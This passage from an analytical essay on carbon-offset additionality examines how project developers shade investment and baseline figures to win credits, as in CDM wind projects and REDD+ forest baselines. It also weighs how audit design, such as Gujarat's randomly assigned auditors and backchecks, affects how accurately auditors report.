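The solution is about 12.1%. If the hurdle is 12%, the wind farm is worth building without credits, so it fails the test. If the developer instead assumes 5% less wind, forecast annual earnings fall to 12.825 and the return to about 11.3%, ignoring running costs. The project now counts as additional, although nothing about the wind, the turbines or the developer's plans has changed. A cut of just under 1% would have been enough. An auditor could hardly call a slightly low wind forecast dishonest, and a bank might prefer one because it is cautious, but it also helps the project qualify for credits.

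A sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the inputs and recalculates the return, is supposed to catch this. *How additional is the CDM?* looked at 30 randomly selected projects and found none in which the developer had varied more than one key input at a time. Nearly all the developers dismissed even the standard variations of up to 10% as implausible.

The Paris mechanism's rules are stricter, at least on paper. An October 2025 draft of UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* required methodologies to vary the main inputs by at least 10%, unless they set their own approach, and to reject any project whose return then reached the hurdle. The mechanism's Supervisory Body adopted a version of UNFCCC's *Investment analysis* (2025) later that month. The draft rule would reject the wind farm, because raising the developer's low forecast by 10% lifts the return to about 12.9%. To pass, the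 developer would have to understate output by about 11%. If the test varied only one input at a time, the developer could instead understate output and the electricity price, and overstate the construction cost, by about 4% each.

The draft also required the figures to match those the developer had shown its own managers and lenders. Some CDM developers reported using one investment analysis to apply for credits and another to apply for loans, and an auditor who obtains the bank's copy can detect the discrepancy. However, carbon market researcher Michaelowa (2025) warned in a comment on an earlier draft that without minimum requirements the procedure could allow "gaming" of scenarios.

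Developers appear to have adjusted their inputs. Almost all Chinese wind projects in the CDM used a government hurdle rate of 8%. Most reported expected returns of 6–7% without credits and 8–10% with them. With credits, very few had returns just below 8%, and many were just above it. Selection could explain part of this pattern, since developers had little reason to submit projects that would miss the hurdle even with credits. But for about 70 projects with returns of 4–6% before credits, developers assumed credit prices as high as €17 to reach 8%, while the median assumption across all registered projects was €10. At €10, more than half of the Vietnamese hydropower projects examined would have missed their hurdles.

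The rules didn't require developers to show that credits would lift a project over the hurdle, so they didn't need to assume such high prices to pass the test. But the high prices show that some developers chose inputs to strengthen their case. The median assumed price roughly followed market prices and professional forecasts, which suggests that the exaggeration was concentrated among projects that needed it to make their case.

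Small adjustments matter most where credits add little to a project's return. *How additional is the CDM?* reports that credits raised the average return on landfill gas projects from 2.5% to 18%, but on wind only from 7.1% to 9.7% and on solar from 6.5% to 7.9%. In a separate sample of 222 registered projects, *Investment Additionality in the CDM* found that 26% gained less than two percentage points. In the wind farm example, a 10% error in forecast output changes the return by 1.6 points, more than the average solar project gained from credits. An auditor would need implausibly good forecasts to tell whether such a project went ahead because of credits, while rough figures would be enough for a typical landfill project.

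### What an auditor can confirm

Most inputs to an investment analysis are partly checkable:

| Input | An auditor can confirm | Still a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | Signed contracts and suppliers' quotes | Allowance for overruns |
| Output | Site measurements and equipment specifications | The forecast for the next 20 years |
| Electricity price | The tariff now in force | Later tariffs |
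| Hurdle | The published rate, or the one the company used before | Whether this developer would refuse a lower return |
| Credit price | Market prices and forecasts on the day | The price when the credits are sold |
| Investment decision | Dates, board minutes and loan applications | What the board would have decided without credits |

Auditors seem to have become better at checking what they can confirm. In a 2007 sample of 31 projects, fewer than half the developers supplied detailed figures for their investment analysis. In a later sample of 29, more than 80% did, and more than 80% of the auditors' reports confirmed that someone had checked at least some of the key assumptions. Yet *How additional is the CDM?* concluded that auditors "still lack an objective basis" for deciding that a developer would not have invested without carbon credits.

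Once the wind farm is running, an auditor can measure its output but can't tell from this what the developer expected when it decided to build. The CDM didn't use later evidence of additionality anyway, because its rules let a project renew its crediting period twice, for 21 years in total, without anyone reassessing whether it was additional.

An accurate estimate of a project's return can still lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion, because investors don't always require returns to meet the hurdle rate. Governments in developing countries were subsidising large hydropower dams long before the CDM existed, often for political or strategic reasons. A dam that returns 7% against a hurdle rate of 8% may be certain to go ahead without carbon credits, but the auditor would find every figure correct and approve it.

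### Barriers and common practice

Barrier analysis was even weaker. A developer could argue that a lack of skilled workers, unfamiliar technology or cautious banks would have stopped the project. Every investment faces obstacles, so the auditor had to judge whether these would really have stopped it and whether credits removed them. *How additional is the CDM?* questions how anyone could show that a given sum from credits is enough to overcome the risk of sandstorm damage to a wind farm. Some people in the market claimed that a good consultant could get any project registered this way.

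In late 2009 the CDM's Executive Board told developers to express barriers as costs wherever possible and include them in the investment analysis. The share of registered projects that relied on barriers without an investment analysis fell from about 24% before 2010 to 1–2% afterwards. UNFCCC now reserves the barrier test mainly for household projects, such as cookstoves, and for small organisations that can't usually borrow. Registries and regulators can evidently reduce the room for judgement without settling what would have happened had a project not gone ahead.

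Common practice analysis doesn't require the auditor to know anyone's motives. If many firms already build wind farms without credits, a new wind farm probably doesn't need them either. The auditor judges one project by what other firms do, and so can misjudge an unusual project, but this evidence is much easier to obtain than evidence of motives.

The CDM's version lost much of this advantage. Under its 2011 guidelines, a technology counted as common practice only if more than 20% of comparable plants, and more than three plants in total, used it. If three of a country's four plants used the same technology, a fifth plant using it would still pass the test. The test also left out other CDM projects. If every new wind farm applied for credits, wind power could never become common practice, however profitable it was.

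Developers could shrink the comparison group further by arguing that conditions differed between regions. In a sample of 30 projects, 24 used an area smaller than the whole country. Chinese and Indian wind developers commonly cited differences in electricity tariffs, labour costs and resources. But in 2009 China had introduced a nationwide wind tariff scheme with four rates that depended on how windy the region was. Auditors could have looked up the tariffs, which are public, but *How additional is the CDM?* found that they had not evaluated the claims about regional investment conditions, and that in nine of the 30 cases they had simply repeated what the developer wrote.

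## How many unearned credits would an honest auditor approve?

Forecasts, tariffs and board minutes are imperfect evidence of what a company would have done without credits, so even an auditor with no reason to favour the developer will reject some projects that needed the credits and approve some that would have gone ahead anyway. The number of unearned credits depends on how often the auditor approves a project that should fail and on which projects apply.

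### The audit as a test with error rates

Let a be the share of applicants that are additional. The auditor passes a share s of these and a share f of the rest. Then:

non-additional share of approvals = (1 − a)f / [(1 − a)f + as]

The top line counts the mistaken approvals and the bottom line counts all approvals.

Suppose 1,000 developers apply and 300 of their projects are additional (a = 30%). An honest auditor passes 90% of the additional projects (270) and mistakenly passes 30% of the other 700 (210), so 210 of the 480 approvals, or 44%, are non-additional. A lenient auditor approves the same 270 additional projects but passes 90% of the other 700 (630), which raises the non-additional share to 70%.

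In this invented example, leniency accounts for 420 of the lenient auditor's 630 mistaken approvals. The other 210 would remain no matter who hired the auditor, because the evidence isn't good enough to catch them.

If the evidence is unrelated to additionality, a stricter auditor does not reduce the non-additional share of approved projects, because additional and non-additional projects pass equally often (s = f). An auditor who passes 90% of everything approves 270 additional projects and 630 others, while one who passes only 10% approves 30 and 70. The non-additional share is 70% in both cases, the same as among the applicants, so a buyer who picks an approved project at random is no safer with the strict auditor. The strict auditor keeps 560 more non-additional projects off the market, but also turns away 240 more additional ones.

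An honest auditor improves the mix of approved projects only as far as the test distinguishes the two groups. How well it does so probably varies a lot by project type, since credits greatly increased the returns on CDM landfill gas projects but barely changed those on solar. For solar, s and f may be so close that replacing a lenient auditor with an honest one would hardly change the mix.

For some project types, the UN's new rules set a standard that 90% of approvals be additional. To meet it in this example, the auditor could mistakenly pass only 30 of the 700 non-additional projects, or about 4%. If f stayed at 30%, three-quarters of the applicants would have to be additional.

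Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff (2006), in *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations*, described additionality testing as a trade-off between two kinds of error. They called the credits from mistaken approvals "phantom reductions" and the savings lost through mistaken refusals "lost opportunities". Tightening a test to reduce one will generally increase the other, so they argued that policymakers have to choose the balance themselves rather than leave it to technical experts.

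Trexler and colleagues thought it might be impossible to measure the error rates precisely, so they rated the common tests in words. A project passes the weakest test if emissions are lower with it than before it. Practically every project passes, additional or not, so s and f are both about 100%. They thought investment analysis could catch most non-additional projects in theory, but rated its performance in practice as moderate to unknown, partly because companies set such different hurdle rates. A short list of approved technologies can exclude nearly all non-additional projects, but it also excludes many additional ones that use other technologies.

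### Who applies

The example assumed that 30% of applicants were additional, but adverse selection can lower that share. Trexler and colleagues expected projects that were going ahead anyway to offer the cheapest credits and often to reach the market first, because their developers don't have to secure income from credits before starting. In their illustration, five billion tonnes of non-additional reductions were available to a market with demand for about 700 million. A test that mistakenly passed only 10% of them would let in 500 million tonnes, enough to meet about 70% of demand.

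Cheap unearned credits also lower the price for every project, and additional projects need the income to go ahead. Suppose the price falls so far that 200 of the 300 additional projects drop out. The honest auditor still approves 210 non-additional projects, along with 90 of the 100 remaining additional ones. Non-additional projects then make up 70% of approvals, the same share as under the lenient auditor before the price fell.

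This feedback partly supports those who blame auditors' incentives. Lenient auditors add to the glut of cheap credits, which worsens the mix of projects that an honest competitor has to judge. If all auditors became accurate, higher prices would attract more additional projects, and developers who expected to fail would have less reason to apply. The formula omits this benefit because it treats a as constant. But the benefit depends on a test that can tell additional projects from non-additional ones, since developers with non-additional projects won't expect to fail an uninformative test.

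*The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2012) simulates a crediting scheme with no auditors. Developing countries, rather than individual projects, earn credits for bringing their transport emissions below a baseline, and they face no penalty for ending up above it. A regulator with no financial interest in the result sets each baseline as a percentage of the emissions it predicts for that country. Nobody falsifies the emissions data, and in the main version each country knows exactly what it would have emitted without the scheme.

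Millard-Ball used real data up to 2002 to predict each country's transport emissions in 2007, and let the regulator adjust its prediction for later changes in national income and oil prices. The median error was still 15.5%. Trying more than 1.3 million statistical models and keeping the one that turned out to be most accurate for 2007 reduced it only to 12.6%.

The cuts countries would make to earn credits were small compared with these errors. At a price of $20 a tonne, credit quality was highest with a baseline of 83% of predicted emissions, but fewer than a quarter of those credits were additional. With more generous baselines, more countries made cuts, but the additional share fell to as little as 10%.

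Countries' better knowledge of their own emissions made the problem worse in some cases, but the problem can arise without it. Suppose two countries would each emit 100 tonnes, and the regulator sets one baseline at 110 and the other at 90. The baselines are right on average, but the errors don't cancel, because the first country can sell ten credits for doing nothing while the second owes nothing. Millard-Ball also ran the simulation with countries that could predict their own emissions only slightly better than the regulator could. When baselines were strict, most of the non-additional credits went to countries that had made no effort and were simply lucky.

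Excluding those countries wouldn't have solved the problem. In one such run, at $20 a tonne, Millard-Ball assumed that the regulator could identify and exclude every country that had made no effort. At most 32% of the credits would then have been additional, because countries that did make cuts also sold credits for the gap between an inflated baseline and what they would have emitted anyway. An auditor who could confirm that a country's policies were real would face the same problem.

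The model covers transport in fast-growing economies, where emissions are unusually hard to predict, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary offset projects. Results improved when the regulator had to predict only one year ahead and credits sold for $50. All the credits could then be additional, but only with a baseline so strict that just two countries, Azerbaijan and Lebanon, made cuts to earn them. The simulation shows that accurate measurement and an unbiased regulator are not enough to prevent unearned credits when the error in the baseline is much larger than the expected savings.

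*Scale and transfers in international emissions offset programs* (van Benthem and Kerr, 2013) modelled forest landowners who know more than the regulator about how much they would clear. The regulator's baselines were right on average across 10,000 simulated plots, but the owners chose which plots to enrol. Assigning one baseline to a whole region reduced the unearned share of credits, because owners could no longer enrol only the plots with generous baselines.

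Discounting means issuing less than one credit for each tonne a project claims. Contrary to a common belief, van Benthem and Kerr's model also shows that it raises the share of credits that are unearned. Suppose the registry halves every award among the honest auditor's original 480 approvals. Perhaps 90 of the 270 additional projects can no longer cover their costs and drop out. The 210 non-additional projects all stay, because even half the credits are extra income for them, and their share rises from 44% to 54%. There are fewer unearned credits in total, so the climate may still benefit, but each credit a buyer gets is more likely to be unearned. Stricter baselines generally improved the quality of credits in the model, though they also discouraged some owners who would have made real savings.

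Evidence from actual projects is thinner, though the study of Chinese manufacturers that Romm and colleagues cite points the same way.

### Over-crediting within the rules

The formula treats each project as either additional or not, but many forest projects prevent some deforestation and claim credit for far more. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues combined six independent evaluations of 44 REDD+ projects. They estimated that 36 of the projects had reduced deforestation, though many of these estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. Together, the 44 projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported. An auditor could have correctly judged most of these projects additional and still approved far too many credits.

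The methodologies help to explain how an honest auditor could approve unearned credits. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project's *Quality assessment of REDD+ carbon credit projects* examined the four Verra methodologies behind almost all REDD+ credits and found that they gave developers a great deal of flexibility. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024) later published the project's work on baselines separately, in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*. Using the main options in the four methodologies, they calculated seven baselines for each of four projects, one each in Brazil, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Peru. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest.

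In the Brazilian project, the seven baselines ranged from 363 to 8,713 hectares of forest loss by 2018, and the developer had used 4,547. Much of this range came from the choice of algorithm for mapping deforestation risk. Two of the methodologies require a map that ranks each patch of forest by its risk of being cleared. The developer predicts how much forest the wider region will lose, assigns the loss to the riskiest patches first, and counts whatever falls inside the project as the baseline. West and colleagues drew the maps with two algorithms from a software package that developers commonly use. Under the same methodology, one algorithm put 8,713 hectares of clearing inside the project over its first five years, and the other put 320.

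Developers are supposed to make several maps and use the most accurate, which ought to limit this freedom. They usually score a map by how well it predicts where forest was cleared in a past period. Scores range from zero for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. Early versions of both methodologies required at least 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the landscape. Later versions tied the minimum to the share of the region that had recently lost its forest, so if 3% of the region had been cleared, a score of 3% could be enough. West and colleagues cite a review of nine projects in which the best map scored 11.7% and three scored below 1%. Auditors had still validated the baselines, and under the looser standard they may have applied the rules correctly.

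Developers appear to have used their freedom mostly to set higher baselines, since 23 of the 28 recalculated baselines were lower than the one the developer had used. But the sample is four projects, and part of the gap comes from differences in deforestation data and unclear instructions in the methodologies. For the Congolese project, West and colleagues had to replace the official reference region, which lay about 650 kilometres away and didn't meet the other methodologies' requirements. The 14-fold range may also overstate how much choice any one developer had, because not every methodology suits every landscape.

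Swinfield and colleagues found similar causes in a larger group. In 17 projects with mapped reference areas, those areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects. As a measure of remoteness, the researchers used travel time to the nearest healthcare, which was about 14 hours on average from one Peruvian project's reference area and more than 25 hours from the project itself. They attributed roughly 57% of the over-crediting to the choice of reference area and 78% to the models that developers used to predict clearing. These shares add up to more than 100% because an adjustment for differences in satellite data worked in the opposite direction. The researchers stress that the division is very uncertain.

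They also found that, for four projects, one of Verra's methodologies, VM0006, gave estimates that did not differ significantly from the independent ones. The rules therefore permitted fairly credible baselines as well as badly inflated ones.

Leakage deductions were flexible too, like baselines. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group, funded the Berkeley research and summarises it in *Exposing the methodological failures of REDD+ forestry projects* (2023). The methodologies prescribed deductions of 10% to 70% for market leakage, but the projects deducted an average of 4.4%. Some developers used exceptions that the rules allowed. One of the four methodologies left out market leakage, and none counted leakage to other countries.

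The Berkeley research also found that developers overstated forest carbon by 23–30%. An auditor who remeasured the trees would catch only part of this error, because developers use a formula to convert measurements such as trunk width and height into carbon. The permitted formulas gave results that differed by up to 80% for the part of the tree above ground and up to 193% for the roots. Developers didn't have to justify their choice of formula or publish their measurements, and none of the 12 whose carbon estimates the researchers examined agreed to share their data.

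These errors multiply. In the hypothetical forest, the developer claimed to have saved 800 hectares holding 300 tonnes each. With a leakage deduction of 4.4%, that comes to about 229,000 credits. Suppose the project really saved 200 hectares holding 240 tonnes each, and 20% of the saving leaked away. It would have earned 38,400 credits, about a sixth of the claim. An auditor who corrected the carbon stock and the leakage deduction but not the baseline would reduce the claim to 153,600 credits, still four times the correct number.

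Carbon Market Watch's *Elastic methodologies enable REDD+ forestry projects to exaggerate climate impact, study reveals* (2023) quotes Barbara Haya, who led the Berkeley research, blaming "a combination of incentives and uncertainty". She said that everyone in the market benefits from more credits, including the registries that write the rules and the auditors who enforce them. The group's own briefing instead called the methodologies the root cause. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a loose methodology lets a developer turn uncertainty into credits, but they suggest different remedies. A registry can tighten its methodologies, change who pays the auditor, or do both.

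### Verra's reply

Verra welcomed the research and did not dispute any of its individual figures. It said most of the findings matched changes it had been working on for two years, including a new methodology for unplanned deforestation, standard rules for leakage and tougher sanctions for auditors who perform poorly. It also noted that some of the researchers had long been outspoken opponents of its approach.

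Verra defended leaving out leakage to other countries. It said that a project in Zambia cannot enforce measures in Zimbabwe, and that monitoring another country's forests could raise questions of sovereignty. It added that every other standard in the market also left this leakage out, though it would review the policy. Verra confused preventing leakage with accounting for it. A developer in Zambia can deduct an estimate of the extra logging elsewhere without having any power to stop it. The estimate would be rough, but leaving leakage out amounts to estimating it at zero, which favours the developer.

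The new methodology, VM0048, came out in November 2023 and removes much of the methodological flexibility. Independent contractors now draw the risk maps for whole jurisdictions, and baselines start from historical averages, so developers can no longer pick a convenient reference region. West and colleagues called this a substantial improvement but warned that a developer could still choose land it knows to be safer than the map indicates, which is a form of adverse selection. The new rules also don't correct the old credits, which were still on sale when West and colleagues published their study in 2024.

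### Could auditors have insisted on caution?

Loose rules don't fully excuse the auditors. An auditor could have cited Verra's instruction to be conservative when a baseline depended on the choice between two algorithms. By asking the developer to run both, an auditor can discover that one permitted map predicts 27 times as much clearing as another, without having to observe a counterfactual.

Some of the Berkeley findings point to carelessness. Carbon Market Watch reports that one developer justified its formula for tree carbon with a paper about nutrients in water. Nearly three-quarters of projects reported no risk from politics, business or other outside human causes, although many were in countries with considerable political risk. An honest auditor could have challenged both within a few hours. The Berkeley Carbon Trading Project concluded that auditors could do more to ensure that calculations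 were accurate or conservative. A news report on the study, reposted by e-mc2.gr as *Rainforest carbon credit schemes misleading and ineffective, finds report*, goes further, saying that auditors often failed to enforce Verra's own rules on generating credits.

Auditors are harder to blame where "conservative" has no agreed meaning. VM0006 defines it numerically in some cases. A developer who predicts rising deforestation from a statistical trend must use the low end of the 95% confidence interval, and an auditor can enforce that by checking the calculation. VM0009, another of the four methodologies, has no such requirement. Where the rules told developers to use the most accurate map, an auditor who demanded the map with the lowest baseline would have put the general instruction to be conservative ahead of a specific one. The Carbon Offset Guide says that auditors and programme staff often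 struggle to judge whether developers are biasing their assumptions.

The objection therefore succeeds for the obvious errors and many of the leakage deductions, and partly succeeds for baselines. A determined auditor could have pushed many developers towards the lower end of the permitted range, especially if the registry had promised to back the auditor. But even the lowest of the seven baselines could be too high, because all of them use past clearing in a wider region to predict how much clearing would happen inside the project, and the developer may have enrolled a forest that nobody was planning to clear.

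## What changes when developers no longer choose and pay the reviewer?

An auditor who didn't depend on the developer for work might have insisted on a lower baseline. The best evidence on how auditors behave when someone else hires them comes from factories rather than forests. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Giles and Coglianese cite this field experiment in their case against client-paid auditing.

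### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an audit every year. The factory hired and paid the auditor, whose job was to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the regulator. On paper, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

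Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, roughly 480 dollars at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost around 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues inferred from this gap that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

Their experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around Gujarat's two largest cities. They put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

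- Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeat measurements are called backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

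Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some of the factories that still hired their own auditors. These auditors had reported airborne particle levels within the legal limit at 93% of factories, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, so false readings fell from about 29% to about 5%. But for airborne particles, auditors still placed 39% of factories in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

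The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them, so better auditors did not cause the improvement. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories in the new system. This strongly supports Giles and Coglianese's view that critics should look at the structure of the market more than at individual firms.

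The factories also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at factories in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of this gap. Capping the highest 0.5% of readings reduces the gap to 0.14, and capping the highest 1% reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are genuine, because those factories had a record of violations.

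The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made the cuts in pollution. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them, threatening closure or ordering the power cut off in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits reduced pollution where a factory had reason to fear the regulator's response.

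Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test the four parts separately, so they tested them only as a package. Nobody can therefore say how much of the improvement came from taking away the factory's choice of auditor. Two other findings, neither from random assignment, suggest that being checked mattered regardless of who hired the auditor. Reported pollution at factories in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. And late in the experiment, auditors who had recently faced a backcheck became more accurate at factories that still hired them directly, apparently because they realised that a college might backcheck them there too.

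The parts probably also depended on one another. An auditor could collect a higher fee and still skip the measurements if nobody checked. With backchecks alone, auditors would still have a reason to seek a reputation for leniency, because factories would decide whom to rehire.

The experiment is also more about dishonesty than self-serving bias, since an auditor who reports a reading without taking it knows the reading is made up. The experiment shows that changing incentives can greatly reduce such fabrication, but a carbon auditor who sincerely finds a generous baseline reasonable may respond less.

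### What a backcheck requires

In Gujarat's second year, an auditor's accuracy score came from a simple calculation for each pollutant:

gap = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings

The auditor's score was the average of two figures, the average gap for water and the average gap for air. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average. The calculation works because a factory's chimney still emits roughly the same gases ten days later, and a second team can measure them with the same equipment.

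A registry could apply the same method to some of the figures behind a carbon credit, but only part of it to a baseline:

| Part of the Gujarat system | Applied to the carbon in a forest | Applied to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Possible | Possible |
| Flat fee from a central fund | Possible | Possible |
| Backcheck | Measure the trees again | Repeat the calculation, or ask for a second opinion |
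| Pay for accuracy | Compare the two measurements | No measured value to compare with |

Lund's proposal that the CDM's board select and pay auditors covers roughly the first two rows.

In the hypothetical forest, the developer might claim 300 tonnes per hectare when the true figure is 240. A second team that measured the trees would find the discrepancy, and the auditor who approved the claim would lose money. But if the second team checked the baseline by applying the same methodology to the same reference area, it would also conclude that 1% of the forest would disappear each year. The auditor would earn the full bonus because the two estimates matched, even though the true rate was 0.4%.

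A second opinion is more useful where the methodology leaves choices open. If one auditor accepts a risk map that predicts 8,713 hectares of clearing and another prefers a map that predicts 320, the registry at least learns how much the prediction depends on the choice of map, though not which auditor is right. If the registry paid both auditors for agreeing, each would have a reason to guess the other's answer, and the safest guess would probably be whatever auditors usually approve.

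A Gujarat auditor could also collect the evidence without relying on the factory's word. An auditor who assesses a baseline works mostly from documents the developer has assembled, no matter who pays the fee. Random assignment could still help, because an assigned auditor has less reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that answering to a client causes bias even when pay is flat. But the Gujarat results can't show how much random assignment would help with baselines.

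### Who pays the verifier in Beijing

China's emissions trading schemes offer a rougher comparison. Firms in these schemes report their own carbon dioxide emissions, and an outside verifier checks the figures. For the first three years of verification in Beijing's pilot scheme, the city government assigned and paid the verifiers. It then made firms choose and pay their own, starting with emissions for 2015.

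There is no sign that firms moved to more lenient verifiers, as they should have if client payment had quickly made some verifiers lenient. Fewer than a third changed verifier, those that changed didn't systematically pick a more lenient or lower-quality one, and an unfavourable result in one year didn't make a change more likely in the next. The average gap between the firms' figures and the verified ones was 17% for 2012, and 4% for both 2014 and 2015.

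This is only weak evidence that client payment is harmless. It covers a single year, and a small gap is hard to interpret because it shrinks both when firms report more accurately and when verifiers stop looking for mistakes. The city also introduced new checks as it stopped paying. Three independent experts scored every verification report for 2015, and the government paid a second verifier to visit about a third of the firms. Those visits turned up no manipulation or collusion. Beijing had in effect dropped one part of the Gujarat system, independent payment, and added another, backchecks. Its experience is compatible with backchecks achieving much of what independent payment can.

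China's national carbon market opened in July 2021, and in March 2022 the environment ministry published details of false emissions data. S&P Global reported that the cases ranged from incompetence to active involvement in falsifying emissions data and coal samples. Li Gao, who ran the ministry's climate change department, promised inspections in which both the inspectors and the companies they visited would be picked at random, according to China Daily. Random inspections suit this problem because an inspector can test coal again. But the Chinese data, like the Gujarat readings, are for emissions that happened, so they can't show whether an independent reviewer would do better on a baseline.

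### The CDM's Executive Board

Offset programmes have had reviewers that developers could not choose or dismiss. Under the CDM, the developer's application went to the host country's government, then to an auditor the developer paid, and finally to the Executive Board. The countries in the Kyoto Protocol elected the Board's ten members.

Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, tested how well this process screened wind farms in India. They collected data on 1,346 wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, of which 476 had registered for CDM credits. They looked for registered farms that were plainly better investments than farms built without credits, which they could do without estimating each farm's profits. A registered farm met this test if an unsubsidised farm built in the same state and year was smaller, less windy and further from a grid connection.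 The registered farm would then very probably have been worth building without credits too.

In 2011, for example, a developer completed a 91.8-megawatt wind farm with CDM support at Jangi in Gujarat. A 7.5-megawatt farm was built without CDM support the same year at Surajbari, ten miles away. Based on wind conditions, the Surajbari farm was expected to produce about 5% less power per megawatt installed, and it was three miles further from the nearest substation.

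Calel and colleagues found that 257 of the 476 registered farms met the test. These farms accounted for 52% of the credits approved for Indian wind power, or about 27 million tonnes. The researchers treat this as a minimum, because a farm can be non-additional even if nobody built a worse one nearby.

The inference from one farm to another is uncertain, because two developers may face different interest rates, or one may have a cost that the data don't show. Calel and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with stricter comparisons. When they required a margin of about 20% on size, wind and distance, the unearned credits fell from 27 million to 16 million. When they required the unsubsidised farm to have no more than half the capacity and half the wind, and to be at least twice as far from the grid, just over 5 million remained, and these are very hard to defend. The 52% figure therefore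 depends on treating fairly small differences between farms as decisive.

They also compared the CDM with a lottery that registered wind farms at random within each state and year. In more than 99% of simulated draws, the lottery gave fewer credits to these obviously profitable farms than the CDM did. This is mostly because the CDM tended to register large farms, which earn more credits. Measured by the number of farms rather than by credits, the CDM's choices looked much like the lottery's. For Indian wind power, then, the approval process worked roughly like a test that passes additional and non-additional projects equally often.

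An unobservable counterfactual can't fully excuse this result. A wind farm's capacity and location are recorded, and anyone can obtain wind data. Calel and colleagues argue that if they could identify these projects from a few characteristics, the regulator should have been able to reject them. The CDM's rules instead directed reviewers to the developer's forecast of its own rate of return.

### Why the Board approved so much

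The Board approved over 95% of the requests that reached it, partly because of its workload. In the last year of the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period, it had to decide nearly 15 applications per working day, and the average time from request to registration fell to 17 days. With so little time, members could hardly recalculate a wind farm's finances from scratch.

The Board was also less independent of governments than of developers. Calel and colleagues cite a study of 1,000 early projects which found that decisions favoured applications from countries with a seat on the Board, even after allowing for other signs of project quality. Transparency International reported in 2011 that some members had aggressively promoted projects from their own countries behind closed doors. Host governments had reason to want credits for the biggest and windiest sites, which contributed most to their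 energy supply but were least likely to need help.

The earlier stages did little to make up for this. Worldwide, host governments approved about 65% of applications. But India's authority judged projects mainly on how much they contributed to development, and didn't assess additionality itself. According to a leaked diplomatic cable from 2008, R. K. Sethi, an official of that authority who also chaired the Executive Board at the time, publicly admitted that the authority took the "project developer at his word". The cables also contain evidence that developers had to arrange their loans before applying, which would have favoured projects that banks already thought sound.

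The auditors then endorsed practically every application that a host government had approved. Four firms handled more than 70% of the applications. When the Board spot-checked one of them, DNV, the firm couldn't show that qualified experts had taken part in its validation work. The Board had few other sources of information, so it often had to rely on the judgement of auditors whom the developers had chosen and paid.

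Calel and colleagues traced 124 unsuccessful applications to Indian wind farms that developers built anyway, which shows that those projects did not need the credits. Even so, this group looked slightly more deserving than the farms that did register. If the unsuccessful farms had been registered, 43% would have met the test for obviously profitable projects, compared with 54% of the registered farms.

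The Board is therefore a poor test of what a truly independent reviewer could achieve. Critics of client-paid auditing can fairly say that the auditors' leniency carried over into the Board's decisions. But the Board also shows that putting an independent body above the auditor is not enough if that body has no time and no evidence of its own, and governments have an interest in approval.

### Chinese manufacturers

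The CDM's screening was more selective for manufacturing firms in China. Chen, Ryan and Xu (2024), in *Firm Selection and Growth in Carbon Offset Markets*, found that only 56% of the projects these firms proposed were registered. This is compatible with the Board's 95% approval rate because the 56% appears to count every proposal, including those that failed before the Board saw them. Chen and colleagues attribute the screening to the Board. Projects with a higher stated return were less likely to register, as the rules intended, but the effect was modest, at 4.4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in the stated return.

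Most of the projects used waste heat and gas, improved energy efficiency or switched fuel. On average, firms had predicted their projects would cut emissions by about 20%. Registered firms' emissions rose by 49% in the four years after the project began, compared with similar firms that hadn't applied. Emissions at firms whose proposals failed rose by 25%. Registered firms produced more, and their emissions per unit of output stayed flat.

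To find out why, Chen and colleagues built a model in which a firm knows its investment costs and how fast it will grow, while the Board has only a rough indication of the costs and no information about growth. The Board rejects projects that look cheap, since a firm would probably carry those out anyway. But a firm that expects to grow quickly may find even an expensive efficiency project worthwhile without credits, so screening on cost lets through many fast-growing firms. In the 2025 version of the paper, they attribute 35 of the 49 percentage points to this selection and the other 14 to the projects themselves, because greater efficiency made it profitable to expand.

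An auditor could visit a coking plant and confirm that the new heat-recovery system was working, but the visit wouldn't show how much the plant's owners had already planned to expand.

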